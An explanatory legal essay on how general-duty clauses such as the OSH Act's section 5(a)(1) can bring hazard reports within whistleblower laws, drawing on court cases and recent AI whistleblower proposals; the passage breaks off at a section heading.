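# General-Duty Clauses and Whistleblower Protection for Reports of Serious Hazards

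## Why it matters whether a reported danger breaks the law

A general-duty clause imposes a broad legal duty to protect people from serious hazards, even where no specific rule exists. The best-known American example, in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (the OSH Act), requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to kill or seriously injure their workers. A whistleblower law forbids an employer to punish a worker for reporting certain things. Most American whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking but not reports of dangers that break no law. If a general-duty clause makes a dangerous condition itself unlawful, a worker who reports the danger is also reporting a breach of law, and may gain protection that would otherwise be missing.

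Catherine Coward was a registered nurse in the adult psychiatric ward of MCG Health in Georgia. After a patient attempted suicide one night, managers asked the staff on duty for statements, and Coward told her supervisor that severe understaffing had made the attempt possible. MCG fired her. She sued under Georgia's whistleblower statute and lost, because the court found no Georgia law that made understaffing a crime and treated staffing as a matter of "internal policy". Ali (2026), in *Filling in the Gap*, a note in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, points out that California requires hospitals to keep particular nurse-to-patient ratios. The same remark could have been a report of a violation there.

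### What whistleblower laws protect

In every American state except Montana, employment is "at will", so an employer may fire a worker without notice or reason unless a contract or law restricts this. Whistleblower laws are exceptions to this rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the core case as an employee who notices that an employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. In that case, the public's interest in enforcing its laws justifies some interference with the employer's freedom to fire. A worker who suffers retaliation can usually sue or complain to a government agency, and may win money or get the old job back.

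Congress protects whistleblowers at private companies through separate statutes for railways, food processing and other sectors rather than through a single law, and the states have added their own. A report that earns protection under one of these laws is called a protected disclosure, and legislatures have defined the term in two ways. Violation-based protection covers only reports of a breach of law, while danger-based protection covers reports of serious danger whether or not any law is broken. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, includes both. Its text, reprinted in the advocacy group PEER's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, protects disclosures that a worker reasonably believes to be evidence of a violation of any law, rule or regulation, and also disclosures of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

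Few states give private workers this much protection. Ali counts New York, Maine and Colorado among the broader ones, but doubts that Colorado's statute covers dangers outside the workplace. The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 174/15* also covers dangers, requiring an employee to believe in good faith that a practice breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger. In most other states, a worker in Coward's position still needs to point to a law.

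### From duty to breach to protected report

Legislatures can supply that law in more than one form. A specific standard is a rule about what an employer must do about a particular hazard: fit a guard to this machine, keep this many nurses on that ward. Such rules are easy to apply, but someone has to write each one, and a new hazard usually arrives before its rule does. A general-duty clause needs no such foresight. The argument that it also helps whistleblowers runs in three steps:

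1. A statute imposes a broad duty to protect people from serious hazards.
2. A serious hazard that the employer leaves in place therefore counts as a breach of the statute.
3. A worker who reports the hazard therefore reports a violation of law, and a whistleblower law that covers only violations protects that worker.

In an example from the Institute for Law & AI to which all three steps apply, a company's tests show that its AI model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that defeats the model's safeguards), gives very effective help to someone trying to make a bioweapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests tells the government. Unless the release broke some law or regulation, California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, would not protect this employee. If a statute required AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent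 mass casualties, the same release might be a breach, and section 1102.5 covers reports of breaches of any state or federal statute. The duty and the protection can be in different statutes, passed by different legislatures, and the drafters of the duty need not have considered whistleblowers.

The duty in that example is a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid causing a stated kind of harm. It resembles a general-duty clause, but a clause like the OSH Act's starts from the condition of a workplace, while a duty of care concerns conduct. If a danger remains after a company has taken every reasonable precaution, there is no breach of the duty of care to report. The ordinary duty of care that judges developed in negligence cases also gives a worker little to report before someone gets hurt. Ali notes that understaffing in nursing is not usually illegal by itself, though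 patients can typically sue over the negligence that results from it. A statute can change this by making the failure to take care a violation in itself. Whether a given statute does so depends on its wording.

### Where the chain can break

Whistleblower protection can depend on whom a legal duty protects and whether breaching it is a crime. Barbara Blackburn, a dental assistant, and Heather Esposito, a dental hygienist, warned their employer in Ohio about a dentist who often came to work hungover and possibly on drugs, and who had seriously injured a patient. Their claim under the state's whistleblower statute failed because the court saw no criminal offense in what they had reported, although a separate claim under judge-made law went forward. An employer's duty to its own workers would have been hard for them to rely on, since the people in danger were patients. Where a whistleblower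 law covers only reports of crimes, it may also not protect someone who reports a breach that leads only to a civil fine.

Broad wording also leaves room to argue over what counts as a hazard. It covers dangers nobody foresaw, but employers object that they cannot tell in advance what it forbids. Courts have some sympathy with this objection. When West Virginia's highest court rejected a fired cable technician's claim in 2023, it quoted an older decision against holding employers liable under a standard "too general to provide any specific guidance". The court was discussing the public policy that a worker must identify in a wrongful-discharge suit, but much the same objection applies to general-duty clauses. Remote dangers are especially difficult. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, expect that fears of highly speculative future harm would probably go unprotected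 even under a pending federal bill that would protect AI workers who report danger.

Statutes differ in what the worker must believe and how far that belief must prove true. The usual test is reasonable belief, meaning a belief that a person with the same knowledge could sensibly hold, even if it proves wrong. According to FindLaw's *Good News for State Employers*, Texas courts use a two-part test when applying a statute that covers only public employees. The worker must actually have believed that the conduct broke a law, and the belief must have been reasonable given the worker's training and experience. A safety engineer may therefore have to meet a stricter test than a cleaner who reports the same leak.

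New York law once protected private employees who reported a danger only if their employer had actually broken a rule. Frank Bordell, a health physicist at General Electric's Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory, calculated that as many as seven employees might have been exposed to radiation above the level that the laboratory had to report to the Department of Energy. He told his superiors and, dissatisfied with their response, then told the department. General Electric suspended him three weeks later and fired him eight days after that. He conceded that the company had not broken any rule, but argued that his reasonable belief should be enough. In *Frank L. Bordell v. General Electric Company* (1995), the New York Appellate Division agreed that a reasonable-belief test would serve the statute's purpose. It still ruled against him because three earlier bills with such a test had failed and the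 legislature had written the test into the law for public employees only. The state's highest court affirmed in 1996. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects employees who reasonably believe that there is either a violation or a substantial and specific danger. Thomson Reuters' *Retaliatory personnel action by employers; prohibition* (2021) gives January 25, 2022 as the end date of the previous version.

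An actual-violation rule like the one that defeated Bordell is especially risky for workers who rely on a general duty. Bordell had a number to compare his calculations with, but a worker who relies on a duty of reasonable care has to guess what a court will later call reasonable, and risks losing the job if the guess is wrong. Under a reasonable-belief rule, the same vagueness may help the worker, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a precaution was adequate.

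A worker can also make a sound report to the wrong person. Ali points out that many state statutes require a worker to tell a supervisor first, while others require a report to the government first, and a worker who makes a mistake can lose all protection. New York requires a worker to make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, except in certain cases, such as when there is an imminent and serious danger to the public or the worker reasonably believes the supervisor would destroy evidence. Bullock and Arnold note that the federal AI bill would cover disclosures to appropriate officials and within the company, but not those to the media or watchdog groups.

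A general duty can bring a report within a whistleblower law, but the worker's remedies depend on that law. A New York worker has two years to sue, can demand a jury, and can win reinstatement, lost wages, legal fees and, for willful or malicious retaliation, punitive damages. Elsewhere the remedies may be much weaker. Open Casebook's *Rights of Workers*, a teaching text on occupational safety law, warns students to be careful about reassuring workers, because many of the protections against retaliation lack "teeth".

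### Two senses of "reportable"

In Bordell's case, "reportable" had its everyday regulatory meaning and described an event that a company must itself report to an agency. In the argument about general duties, the word concerns the worker's report. A general-duty clause makes a hazard fully reportable in this sense only if an agency can act on the breach, for instance by inspecting, issuing a citation or imposing a penalty, and the law protects the person who reported it. In practice, one condition sometimes holds without the other.

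Todd Jarrell, a West Virginia cable technician, reported conduct that the authorities had the power to act on, but his report was not protected. He found that co-workers were sabotaging their company's communication lines to earn overtime repairing them, and he alleged that someone had died because lines were down during a medical emergency. He told his supervisor and then upper management, and the company, Frontier, fired him within a year. Sabotage of this kind is a crime in West Virginia, but the court held that the criminal statute protected property and did not announce a public policy strong enough to support his claim. The result is a problem for the argument that a legal duty leads to protection for people who report its breach, because Jarrell lost his job after reporting a clear breach of a specific criminal law and had no claim.

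The law can also protect a worker who reports a danger that breaks no law. California bars hospitals from punishing a health worker for a complaint about patient safety, even one that alleges nothing illegal. New York's statute would protect a nurse who reported an understaffed ward that she reasonably believed posed a substantial and specific danger, even if the ward broke no staffing rule. In such cases, an inspector may have nothing to enforce. A reasonable-belief test also protects a worker who reasonably but mistakenly reports a violation.

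### Why the question arose for AI

In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign promises never to criticize it or else lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. On June 4 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, six of them anonymously. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to the loss of control of autonomous systems. The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account while government oversight was lacking. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections would not help them because these "focus on illegal activity", whereas many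 of the risks were "not yet regulated". One signatory, William Saunders, attached the letter to his Senate testimony that September (Saunders, 2024).

The letter asked for promises from companies, not for legislation. Its signatories wanted an end to non-disparagement agreements over risk-related concerns, an anonymous channel to boards, regulators and independent experts, a culture of open criticism, and no retaliation against people who went public after other routes had failed. Their diagnosis nevertheless suggests that lawmakers could either extend whistleblower protection to reports of danger or make the dangerous conduct unlawful, so that existing protection covers reports of it.

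Bullock and Arnold, who favor the first remedy, explain why AI workers are so likely to lack a law to point to. They imagine a company whose tests show that a new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company releases the model with flimsy safeguards and misstates the test results in public. A creative prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but beforehand it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. They compare this to the case of Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had settled whether Napster was legal, sites with slightly different technology had replaced it, and the Supreme Court did not rule on those until 2005.

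Whether conduct is illegal also affects what a worker may reveal. Federal law gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Much of what an AI worker knows about a model's dangers is likely to be a trade secret. A whistleblower law that covered reports of danger could protect the worker's job without extending this immunity to reports of lawful dangers, unless it also dealt with trade secrets. If a legal duty made the danger unlawful, the immunity would cover confidential reports of it.

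Legislators have tried both remedies. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of substantial and specific danger. California's SB 53, now law, already protects some danger reports, but *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticizes it for covering only risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The second remedy, a duty of care for developers of the largest models, appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

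The idea returned in September 2026, when senators were discussing a federal duty of care for AI developers, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were also debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a duty would make a breach reportable in the first sense. Nobody outside the talks could judge the second, because the negotiators had published no text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By October 1, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that efforts to pass binding safeguards had stalled in Congress.

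## What the OSH Act's general duty clause requires

Section 5(a)(1) of the OSH Act requires every employer to give its employees jobs and a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are causing or "likely to cause" death or serious physical harm. Section 5(a)(2) separately requires employers to obey the specific standards that the Secretary of Labor issues. An employer can therefore violate federal law by exposing employees to a danger that no standard mentions, and the argument about whistleblowers depends on this. But courts have limited the clause, and many serious hazards fall outside it.

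Congress expected the Labor Department to write detailed standards that would still leave gaps. Judge Rogers (2014), in *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez*, quoted a House committee's explanation that the general duty clause would protect people who worked in "such unique circumstances that no standard has yet been enacted" to cover them. Some of the gaps have lasted for half a century. J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a rule on workplace heat that the government hopes to finish in October 2027 and a rule on violence in health care on which it plans no action for at least a year. Until such rules exist, the clause is the main federal tool against both dangers. Where a standard expressly covers a hazard, the standard applies instead of the clause.

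The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the clause by issuing citations, which order the employer to fix the hazard and usually propose a fine. An employer that objects gets a hearing before an administrative law judge. It can then ask the independent Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission to review the result, and then appeal to a federal appeals court. The Secretary of Labor must prove every element of the violation. Appeals judges accept the factual findings if a reasonable person could have reached them on the evidence, so a ruling that upholds a citation often means only that the evidence was enough to support those findings.

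### Why "free" does not mean free of every danger

In 1973 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit had to decide how literally to take the word "free" in the general duty clause. Two years earlier O. C. Smith, a foreman at a motel construction site in Arlington, Virginia, was riding on the running board of a front-end loader driven by one of his subordinates when the engine stalled on an earthen ramp and the loader swerved. Smith jumped, and the loader toppled off the ramp and killed him. The Labor Department cited his employer, National Realty, for permitting an employee to ride on moving equipment. The company had an oral policy against riding, and Smith's supervisor testified that he had stopped the four or five riders he had seen in the previous two years.

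In *National Realty and Construction Company v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, Judge Wright (1973) held that the clause covers only preventable hazards. He reasoned that "free" is an absolute word, so a workplace cannot be just "reasonably free" of a hazard. But Congress also meant the duty to be achievable, and no employer can stop every reckless or suicidal employee. Dangerous conduct is unpreventable if it is so odd that conscientious safety experts would not plan for it, or if stopping it would take methods of hiring, training, monitoring or discipline so untested or so expensive that experts would broadly agree they were infeasible. The employer must exclude all other hazardous conduct completely.

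National Realty won, although Wright thought it "quite unlikely" that the riding at its site had been unpreventable. The only inspector who testified said the fix was to tell drivers not to allow riders. Members of the Review Commission later suggested a written policy, no-riding signs, automatic dismissal for riders and another way of getting around the site. Nobody had presented evidence for these measures at the hearing, so the company never had a chance to answer them. Wright held that the Secretary must name the particular steps the employer should have taken and show that they were feasible and likely to help. Without that requirement, OSHA could pick its targets almost at will, because under so broad a duty "violations exist almost everywhere".

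Two points in the opinion matter to people who report hazards. First, a violation can exist before anyone behaves dangerously or gets hurt, if a safety program has a gap that the employer could feasibly close. Second, a death does not prove a violation. Wright accepted that National Realty may well have breached its duty to Smith, but he still reversed the $300 fine because the government had not shown what the company should have done differently.

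### The four elements

Later courts turned Wright's requirements into a four-element test. In the form Rogers used, a workplace activity or condition must have presented a hazard to an employee; the employer or its industry must have recognized the hazard; the hazard must have caused, or been likely to cause, death or serious physical harm; and a feasible means of eliminating or materially reducing it must have existed.

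The Review Commission has narrowed what counts as a hazard in two ways. OSHA must describe the hazard by what could physically hurt someone, and may not define it as the absence of the precaution OSHA wants. In a case about an open roof edge, for example, the hazard would be the fall, not the missing guardrail. Otherwise, proving the hazard would also prove that the employer needed the guardrail. The hazard must also consist of conditions or practices that the employer can control.

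Recognition is judged objectively, so an employer that knows nothing of a danger can still breach the clause if safety experts familiar with the industry know of it. Wright took this from a speech by Representative Daniels, who proposed the amendment that became the present clause. Daniels told the House that whether a hazard is recognized depends on "the standard of knowledge in the industry". However, if the employer itself knew of the danger, OSHA does not need to show that anyone else in the industry did.

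The employer's own records can be the best evidence of such knowledge, as in SeaWorld's case. On February 24, 2010, Dawn Brancheau, a trainer at its Orlando park, was lying on a platform just below the surface of a pool during a show. Tilikum, the killer whale next to her, was supposed to imitate her by rolling over, but instead he seized her and pulled her into the pool, where she drowned. SeaWorld argued that working with its whales was not a recognized hazard because its training and safety program controlled the risk. Its trainers conditioned the whales with food and other rewards and learned to spot "precursors", the behavior that tends to come before aggression.

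Rogers and one colleague relied on SeaWorld's own records to reject the argument. Tilikum had killed a trainer in Vancouver in 1991, and SeaWorld's special rules for him required guests and most staff to stay at least five feet behind the pool walls or three feet from his head. Its incident reports described whales that bit trainers, lunged at them from the water and pulled them in. In 2006, one whale repeatedly dragged a trainer underwater for about ten minutes. According to several reports, the whale had shown no warning signs or had ignored emergency signals. Managers had circulated comments urging caution around all the whales. Rogers treated SeaWorld's precautions with Tilikum as evidence that it knew he was dangerous.

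This rule puts companies that keep honest incident reports at a disadvantage to careless ones, because the reports give OSHA proof that the company recognized the hazard. The objective test reduces the problem, since an employer that writes nothing down can still be held to what the rest of its industry recognizes. But when a hazard is unique to one company, its internal documents may be the only proof, and the employees who have read them may be the only people outside management who know it exists.

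A hazard can meet the requirement that it be likely to cause death or serious harm even if the chance of such harm is small. Wright assumed that any single ride on a loader was less than 50% likely to end in a serious mishap, but he refused to apply a mathematical test. It is enough that a practice could lead to serious harm in some way other than "a freakish or utterly implausible concurrence of circumstances".

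Employers usually have the most to argue about on whether abatement is feasible. Rogers defined a feasible measure as one that is "economically and technologically capable of being done". It need not be customary in the industry, and expense alone does not make it infeasible. Wright excluded measures that would clearly threaten the employer's survival. He thought the Secretary should impose those through regulations, after hearing from the industry, instead of by citing one company. If an employer already has safety procedures, OSHA must prove that they are inadequate. SeaWorld also lost on feasibility. After Brancheau's death it had put distance or barriers between Tilikum and his trainers and stopped all performances in deep water with any whale, so it could hardly argue that such measures were impossible.

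The D.C. Circuit also requires the Secretary to prove that a reasonably prudent employer familiar with the industry would have protected against the hazard in the way the citation demands. This brings the clause closer to a duty of care than Wright suggested when he wrote that employers must take more than merely reasonable precautions because they have so much control over their workers. In practice, an employer must eliminate preventable hazards completely, but which hazards count as preventable depends heavily on the judgment of sensible people in the industry.

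### A ruptured pipe at a Texas gas well

A recent case shows how the elements apply when the employer controls only part of the danger. In December 2022, several contractors were working on a gas well in San Augustine County, Texas. Jaguar Energy Services ran the frac stack, an assembly of valves that controls a well's flow and pressure. Reliance Well Services ran the tank that drew pressure off. TCP Specialists had a crew of three doing wireline work, lowering tools into the well on a cable. During the crew's second operation, a TCP supervisor saw that the pressure had nearly doubled and sent a colleague to tell the wellsite's general supervisor.

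A small group gathered at the wellhead. The general supervisor told a Jaguar supervisor to release the pressure slowly, but the Jaguar supervisor opened one valve without making sure another was fully shut. The pressure rushed into a pipe that Jaguar had borrowed from Reliance that day, and neither company knew the pipe had corroded. It burst and whipped around, throwing one person nearly sixty feet. The general supervisor and a Jaguar employee died, and a TCP employee went to the hospital.

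OSHA cited TCP for letting its employees stand needlessly close to the frac stack and the pipe. Writing for the D.C. Circuit in *TCP Specialists, LLC v. Secretary of Labor*, Judge Henderson upheld the citation on June 12, 2026. TCP objected that "close proximity" merely meant the lack of a buffer zone, the precaution OSHA wanted. Henderson answered that the citation named the physical sources of danger, the frac stack and the pressurized pipe, and that a dangerous operation usually threatens only people near it.

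The evidence that the hazard was recognized came from a TCP supervisor, who testified that he knew a pipe could explode, rupture and whip around while a well was losing pressure. The law attributes a supervisor's knowledge to the employer. The deaths and injuries were enough to show that the hazard could kill.

On abatement, OSHA's expert, a safety consultant with about thirty-five years in the industry, testified that companies routinely keep nonessential workers 100 feet away during comparable operations. Neither of the TCP employees inside that distance needed to be there. One could have spoken to the general supervisor almost anywhere on the site, and the other did not yet have to monitor the pressure and could have done so from farther away. TCP's own expert agreed that a 100-foot zone would have reduced the risk. Investigators had found pipe fragments more than 100 feet away, but the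 accident had injured nobody at that distance, and the administrative law judge was entitled to give more weight to the absence of injuries there. TCP could not rely on its existing precautions because its employees testified that it had none for this hazard. They had held a safety meeting that morning without discussing pressurized equipment.

TCP also argued, correctly, that it controlled neither the pipe nor the valves. OSHA had proposed tying down the pipe, but the administrative law judge rejected that measure because TCP had no authority to impose it. TCP did control where its own employees stood, however, and it had to pay $6,250 for failing to move them back. A general-duty ruling decides what one employer should have done and does not create a specific standard for others. Henderson added in a footnote that her decision did not require a 100-foot zone at every such operation.

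The ruling also means that a worker on a site with several contractors can correctly report a danger but be wrong about which employer is in breach. Suppose a TCP employee had noticed the corrosion and reported the pipe. The pipe was a deadly hazard, but TCP could not repair it, so the report would not clearly have described a violation by TCP unless the employee added that the crew was standing too close to it. The report might instead have described a violation by Jaguar or Reliance.

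### Exposure to the risk, whatever caused the accident

On May 2, 2018, in Jacksonville, Florida, a crew leader for the utility contractor Henkels & McCoy was removing old utility poles with a digger derrick, a truck with a seat and a hydraulic boom on its bed. Eighteen bolts held the boom and seat to the truck. After one bolt sheared off, an apprentice checked the rest and reported that none was loose, and the crew leader went back to work. The boom then came off the truck and threw him onto the pavement, killing him.

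The manufacturer instructed owners in its manual to test the bolts' tightness every year with a torque wrench. Henkels did this itself until 2007, when it hired an outside company to inspect its derricks. It left torque testing out of that contract because it planned to keep doing the tests, but it never did them. OSHA cited Henkels for exposing employees to the danger of being struck or crushed by a badly maintained boom.

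The general duty clause covers exposure to a hazard. In *Henkels & McCoy, Inc. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, Judge Luck (2026) held for the Eleventh Circuit in April that Henkels had exposed its employees to a serious risk by sending them to work under and around booms whose bolts it had not tested, "whether the hazard ever came to pass or not". Henkels had a good argument about the accident. Its expert concluded that the bolts had been tight enough, that the joint had a faulty design, and that a torque test would not have revealed the fault. The manufacturer had also recalled the machine five months after the death because the bolts could break. The court held that this evidence was irrelevant to whether Henkels had exposed its employees to a hazard. Likewise, OSHA had to show that testing would have materially reduced the hazard in general, even if it could not have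 saved the crew leader.

A decal on the derrick was evidence that the hazard was recognized. It warned that failure to inspect and properly torque the bolts could lead to structural failure and death. Henkels argued that "inspect and properly torque" warned only against neglecting both steps, but the argument failed and the company had to pay $12,934.

The Eleventh Circuit's opinion is unpublished, so it has less authority than *TCP Specialists*, but its reasoning follows from what Wright wrote in 1973 about safety programs with gaps that could be fixed. This is also the part of the clause most useful to a worker who speaks up early. If a mechanic at Henkels had reported the untested bolts in 2017, he or she would have been reporting a violation, even though no boom had fallen and even if the bolts were tight.

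### Fines and the number of citations

The civil penalties in these cases are small for accidents that killed people. In SeaWorld's case, the Labor Department proposed $70,000 for a willful violation, and the administrative law judge reduced this to $7,000 after finding the violation serious but not willful. A violation is serious if there is a substantial probability of death or serious physical harm, unless the employer did not know of the violation and could not have learned of it with reasonable diligence. Wright noted that the Act's heavy criminal fines and prison terms apply to willful violations of the regulations that result in death, not to violations of the general duty. The clause is therefore of little use under whistleblower laws that cover only reports of crimes.

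Court decisions are a poor guide to how often general duty clause citations fail, and they don't show how often OSHA uses the clause. An employer that accepts a citation pays the fine and fixes the problem without going before a judge. The disputes that reach an appeals court are those a company thought worth several years of legal fees. In its 2025 proposal to narrow the clause, OSHA gives no count of past citations and no failure rate. It says only that many citations of employers in entertainment and similar fields are for ordinary dangers, such as forklifts and grounds machinery.

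### The objection that the clause is too vague

Employers have argued since the 1970s that such a general duty does not give them fair notice of what the law requires. Wright conceded that any general obligation has this problem. Part of his answer was that if an employer had no reason to know its safety program was defective, the Commission could order it to fix the defect without imposing a fine.

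Courts have refused to strike down the whole clause, and have dealt with objections in particular cases by limiting what it covers. Rogers limited it to preventable hazards, and to cases where a reasonably prudent employer in the industry would have known that the law required the proposed precaution. SeaWorld said it had no such notice, pointing out that California's safety agency had not cited its San Diego park after a whale dragged a trainer underwater there. Rogers replied that a different agency had inspected a different park, and that the California agency's report had warned that only ending work in the water could guarantee the trainers' safety.

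TCP also argued, more narrowly, that pressurized equipment is everywhere in the oil and gas industry, so if standing near it is a violation, nobody can know how to comply. Henderson agreed that standing near such equipment is not in itself a violation. But the citation concerned people standing near it during the release of pressure, and TCP had described the hazard that way itself in an earlier filing.

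These replies work well for hazards such as loaders and gas wells, where experts can testify to what careful companies do, but less well for new hazards. The clause is supposed to cover dangers that rule-writers did not foresee, but the courts have kept it constitutional by requiring that the employer or its industry already know about the danger and that a prudent employer know what to do about it. OSHA can therefore use the clause before a rule exists, but it cannot easily do so before that shared knowledge exists.

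### Dangers that are part of the job

The judges in SeaWorld's case also disagreed about work that is dangerous by design. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge and now a Supreme Court justice, dissented from Rogers's opinion. He relied on *Pelron*, a 1986 decision in which the Review Commission threw out a citation against a chemical manufacturer. OSHA had defined the hazard as the possibility that unreacted ethylene oxide would accumulate, and the Commission said that no employer could remove every risk that comes with a dangerous business. Kavanaugh took this to mean that the Labor Department may not penalize an industry's normal activities. He argued that playing with whales was as much a part of SeaWorld's show as tackling is of football or speeding is of stock car racing.

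Rogers read *Pelron* as applying the rule that a hazard must be preventable. OSHA had identified no preventable hazard there and had not shown that Pelron's safety program was inadequate. SeaWorld, by contrast, could keep its trainers at a distance and still put on a show, and had done so since 2010 with no suggestion that profits had suffered. She added that construction, logging and firefighting are dangerous by nature and that OSHA regulates them all. Kavanaugh replied that a builder sells a building and can make it more safely, whereas in sports and entertainment "the product is the production".

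Rogers had the stronger argument about SeaWorld itself, because the company had already shown that the precautions were workable. Kavanaugh's strongest argument was that the Labor Department had no principled way to distinguish SeaWorld from football. The department had assured the court that it would never ban tackling, since contact is intrinsic to football, but he argued that the National Football League could play without punt returns much as SeaWorld could perform without close contact. The majority declined to offer a distinction because SeaWorld had not raised the comparison before the Commission. Kavanaugh also doubted that Congress had silently given the department power over sports and entertainment in 1970, and would have left such choices to Congress, the states and the law of negligence.

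Eleven years later the government largely came to agree with him. On July 1, 2025, OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025) proposed that the clause should not require employers to remove hazards that arise from "inherently risky employment activities" if three conditions hold. The activity must be integral to the essential function of a professional or performance-based occupation, the hazard must be impossible to eliminate without fundamentally altering or prohibiting the activity, and the employer must have made reasonable efforts to control the hazard that do not change the nature of the activity. The proposal lists sectors where this might apply, including live entertainment, animal handling, professional and extreme sports, motorsports, combat simulation training and dangerous kinds of journalism.

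OSHA's legal argument relies on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political significance. The Supreme Court used this reasoning in 2022 to block OSHA's rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested for COVID-19. OSHA argues that the phrase "recognized hazards" is too general to give it power over the basic design of sports and performances.

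People disagree about how far the exemption would reach. OSHA expected it to affect only about 1,500 workers at some 514 employers and to save those employers a total of $514,000 a year. Mondaq's *OSHA's Proposed General Duty Clause Modifications*, an article by the management-side law firm Ogletree, blames the hostile reaction on a misunderstanding of a narrow proposal. Jenner & Block's *OSHA's Deregulatory Agenda Takes Shape* (2025) points out that the agency's reasoning applies to all inherently risky work, not only shows and games. The proposed text allows this reading because OSHA defined none of the key terms, asked the public which ones needed definitions, and described its list of sectors as incomplete.

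Opponents worry mainly about who would decide whether the exemption applies. *The Regulatory Review's Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law* calls the clause a safety net and objects that the exemption would apply if an employer determined that it could not eliminate the hazard. The proposed text does not give employers the final say, and an inspector could still dispute the claim. But the employer would make the judgment first, and a worker who disagreed would have to argue about what is "integral" to the job as well as what is dangerous. OSHA received 865 comments, and the National Education Association (the country's largest labor union), the Economic Policy Institute and the consumer group Public Citizen all urged it to drop the idea.

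OSHA's July 2026 regulatory agenda still listed the proposal as a proposed rule, with public hearings in August and no date for a final version. Sidley's *OSHA Schedules Public Hearings on Deregulatory Proposals* (2026) also expected the hearings to cover the general duty clause. But OSHA's detailed timetable (2026) scheduled sessions between August 19 and 26 on respirators, fixed ladders, chemicals and safety colors, and none on the clause.

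If OSHA adopts the rule, the same danger could be a violation in one state and lawful in another. Twenty-two states and territories, including California, run their own safety programs for private employers, and OSHA's preliminary view is that they would not have to make the same change. A trainer who reported close contact with whales in San Diego might then be reporting a violation, while a trainer who made the same complaint in Orlando, where federal OSHA covers private employers, might not.

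### Serious hazards that are not violations

Section 5(a)(1) protects only employees. Kavanaugh observed that the Labor Department had never claimed authority under the Act to protect spectators from foul balls or flying hockey pucks. Catherine Coward, the Georgia nurse, would have lost if she had relied on the clause, because her warning about understaffing concerned a patient's safety. A warning that thin staffing left nurses open to attack would have come closer to describing a hazard the clause covers.

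Some harmful employment policies are also lawful under the clause. In 1984 the D.C. Circuit considered an American Cyanamid rule that barred women of childbearing age from jobs with high lead exposure unless they had been surgically sterilized. The court held that the clause applies to physical workplace conditions, not policies, and that the rule did not affect employees while they were at work. But an employer cannot always avoid the clause by calling its conduct a policy. Luck treated Henkels's maintenance practice as a possible hazard because the untested bolts put people at risk on the job.

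An employer also does not breach the clause by failing to stop what it cannot control. In 1995, an administrative law judge ruled that Megawest, an apartment management company, could not have prevented violent acts by residents of the buildings it managed. An employer that has taken adequate precautions does not breach the clause by leaving some risk in place. In 2006, the Review Commission considered letter carriers who walked their routes in the dark, at risk from passing cars. The Postal Service already gave them reflective clothing. OSHA wanted clothing that met an industry standard, but could not show that cars had hit carriers because drivers failed to see the existing gear, or that the new clothing would have made any difference.

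The general duty clause does not cover hazards that neither the employer nor its industry yet recognizes, or hazards that nobody has a workable way to fix, even though both can be deadly. The gap is widest for new technologies and newly suspected diseases, where an employee may be the first to see a danger that managers and competitors do not yet believe in. If the employee's report convinces the employer, the hazard may become a recognized one, and leaving it alone may then violate the clause, even if there was no violation when the employee made the report.

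Several of these limits depend on facts that a worker who spots a hazard is unlikely to have, such as what other companies know, what a remedy would cost, or which contractor has authority over a pipe. OSHA can call experts to answer such questions months after an accident, but the worker has to decide whether to speak up long before that. How much of the legal analysis the worker must get right depends on which law protects the report. One such law is section 11(c), the OSH Act's own ban on retaliation.

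## How section 11(c) protects a worker who reports a hazard

Section 11(c) of the OSH Act forbids any person to fire or otherwise discriminate against an employee for filing a complaint "under or related to this Act". It also covers employees who start a proceeding under the Act, testify in one, or exercise a right that the Act gives them. The wording does not require the complaint to be correct, so section 11(c) can protect an employee who reports a hazard without knowing all the facts needed for a citation, even if OSHA could never prove a violation. Its weaknesses are that it covers only dangers at work, gives the employee just 30 days to ask the Labor Department for help, and lets the department decide whether to take the employer to court.

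OSHA interprets the section in its regulations (29 CFR part 1977) and in two guides for its investigators, the *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act)*, last revised in January 2019, and the *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022). Both guides carry a notice that they create no new legal duties, and courts need not follow them. But few section 11(c) cases reach a judge, so most workers' complaints depend on how the investigators interpret the law.

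### Whom a worker may tell

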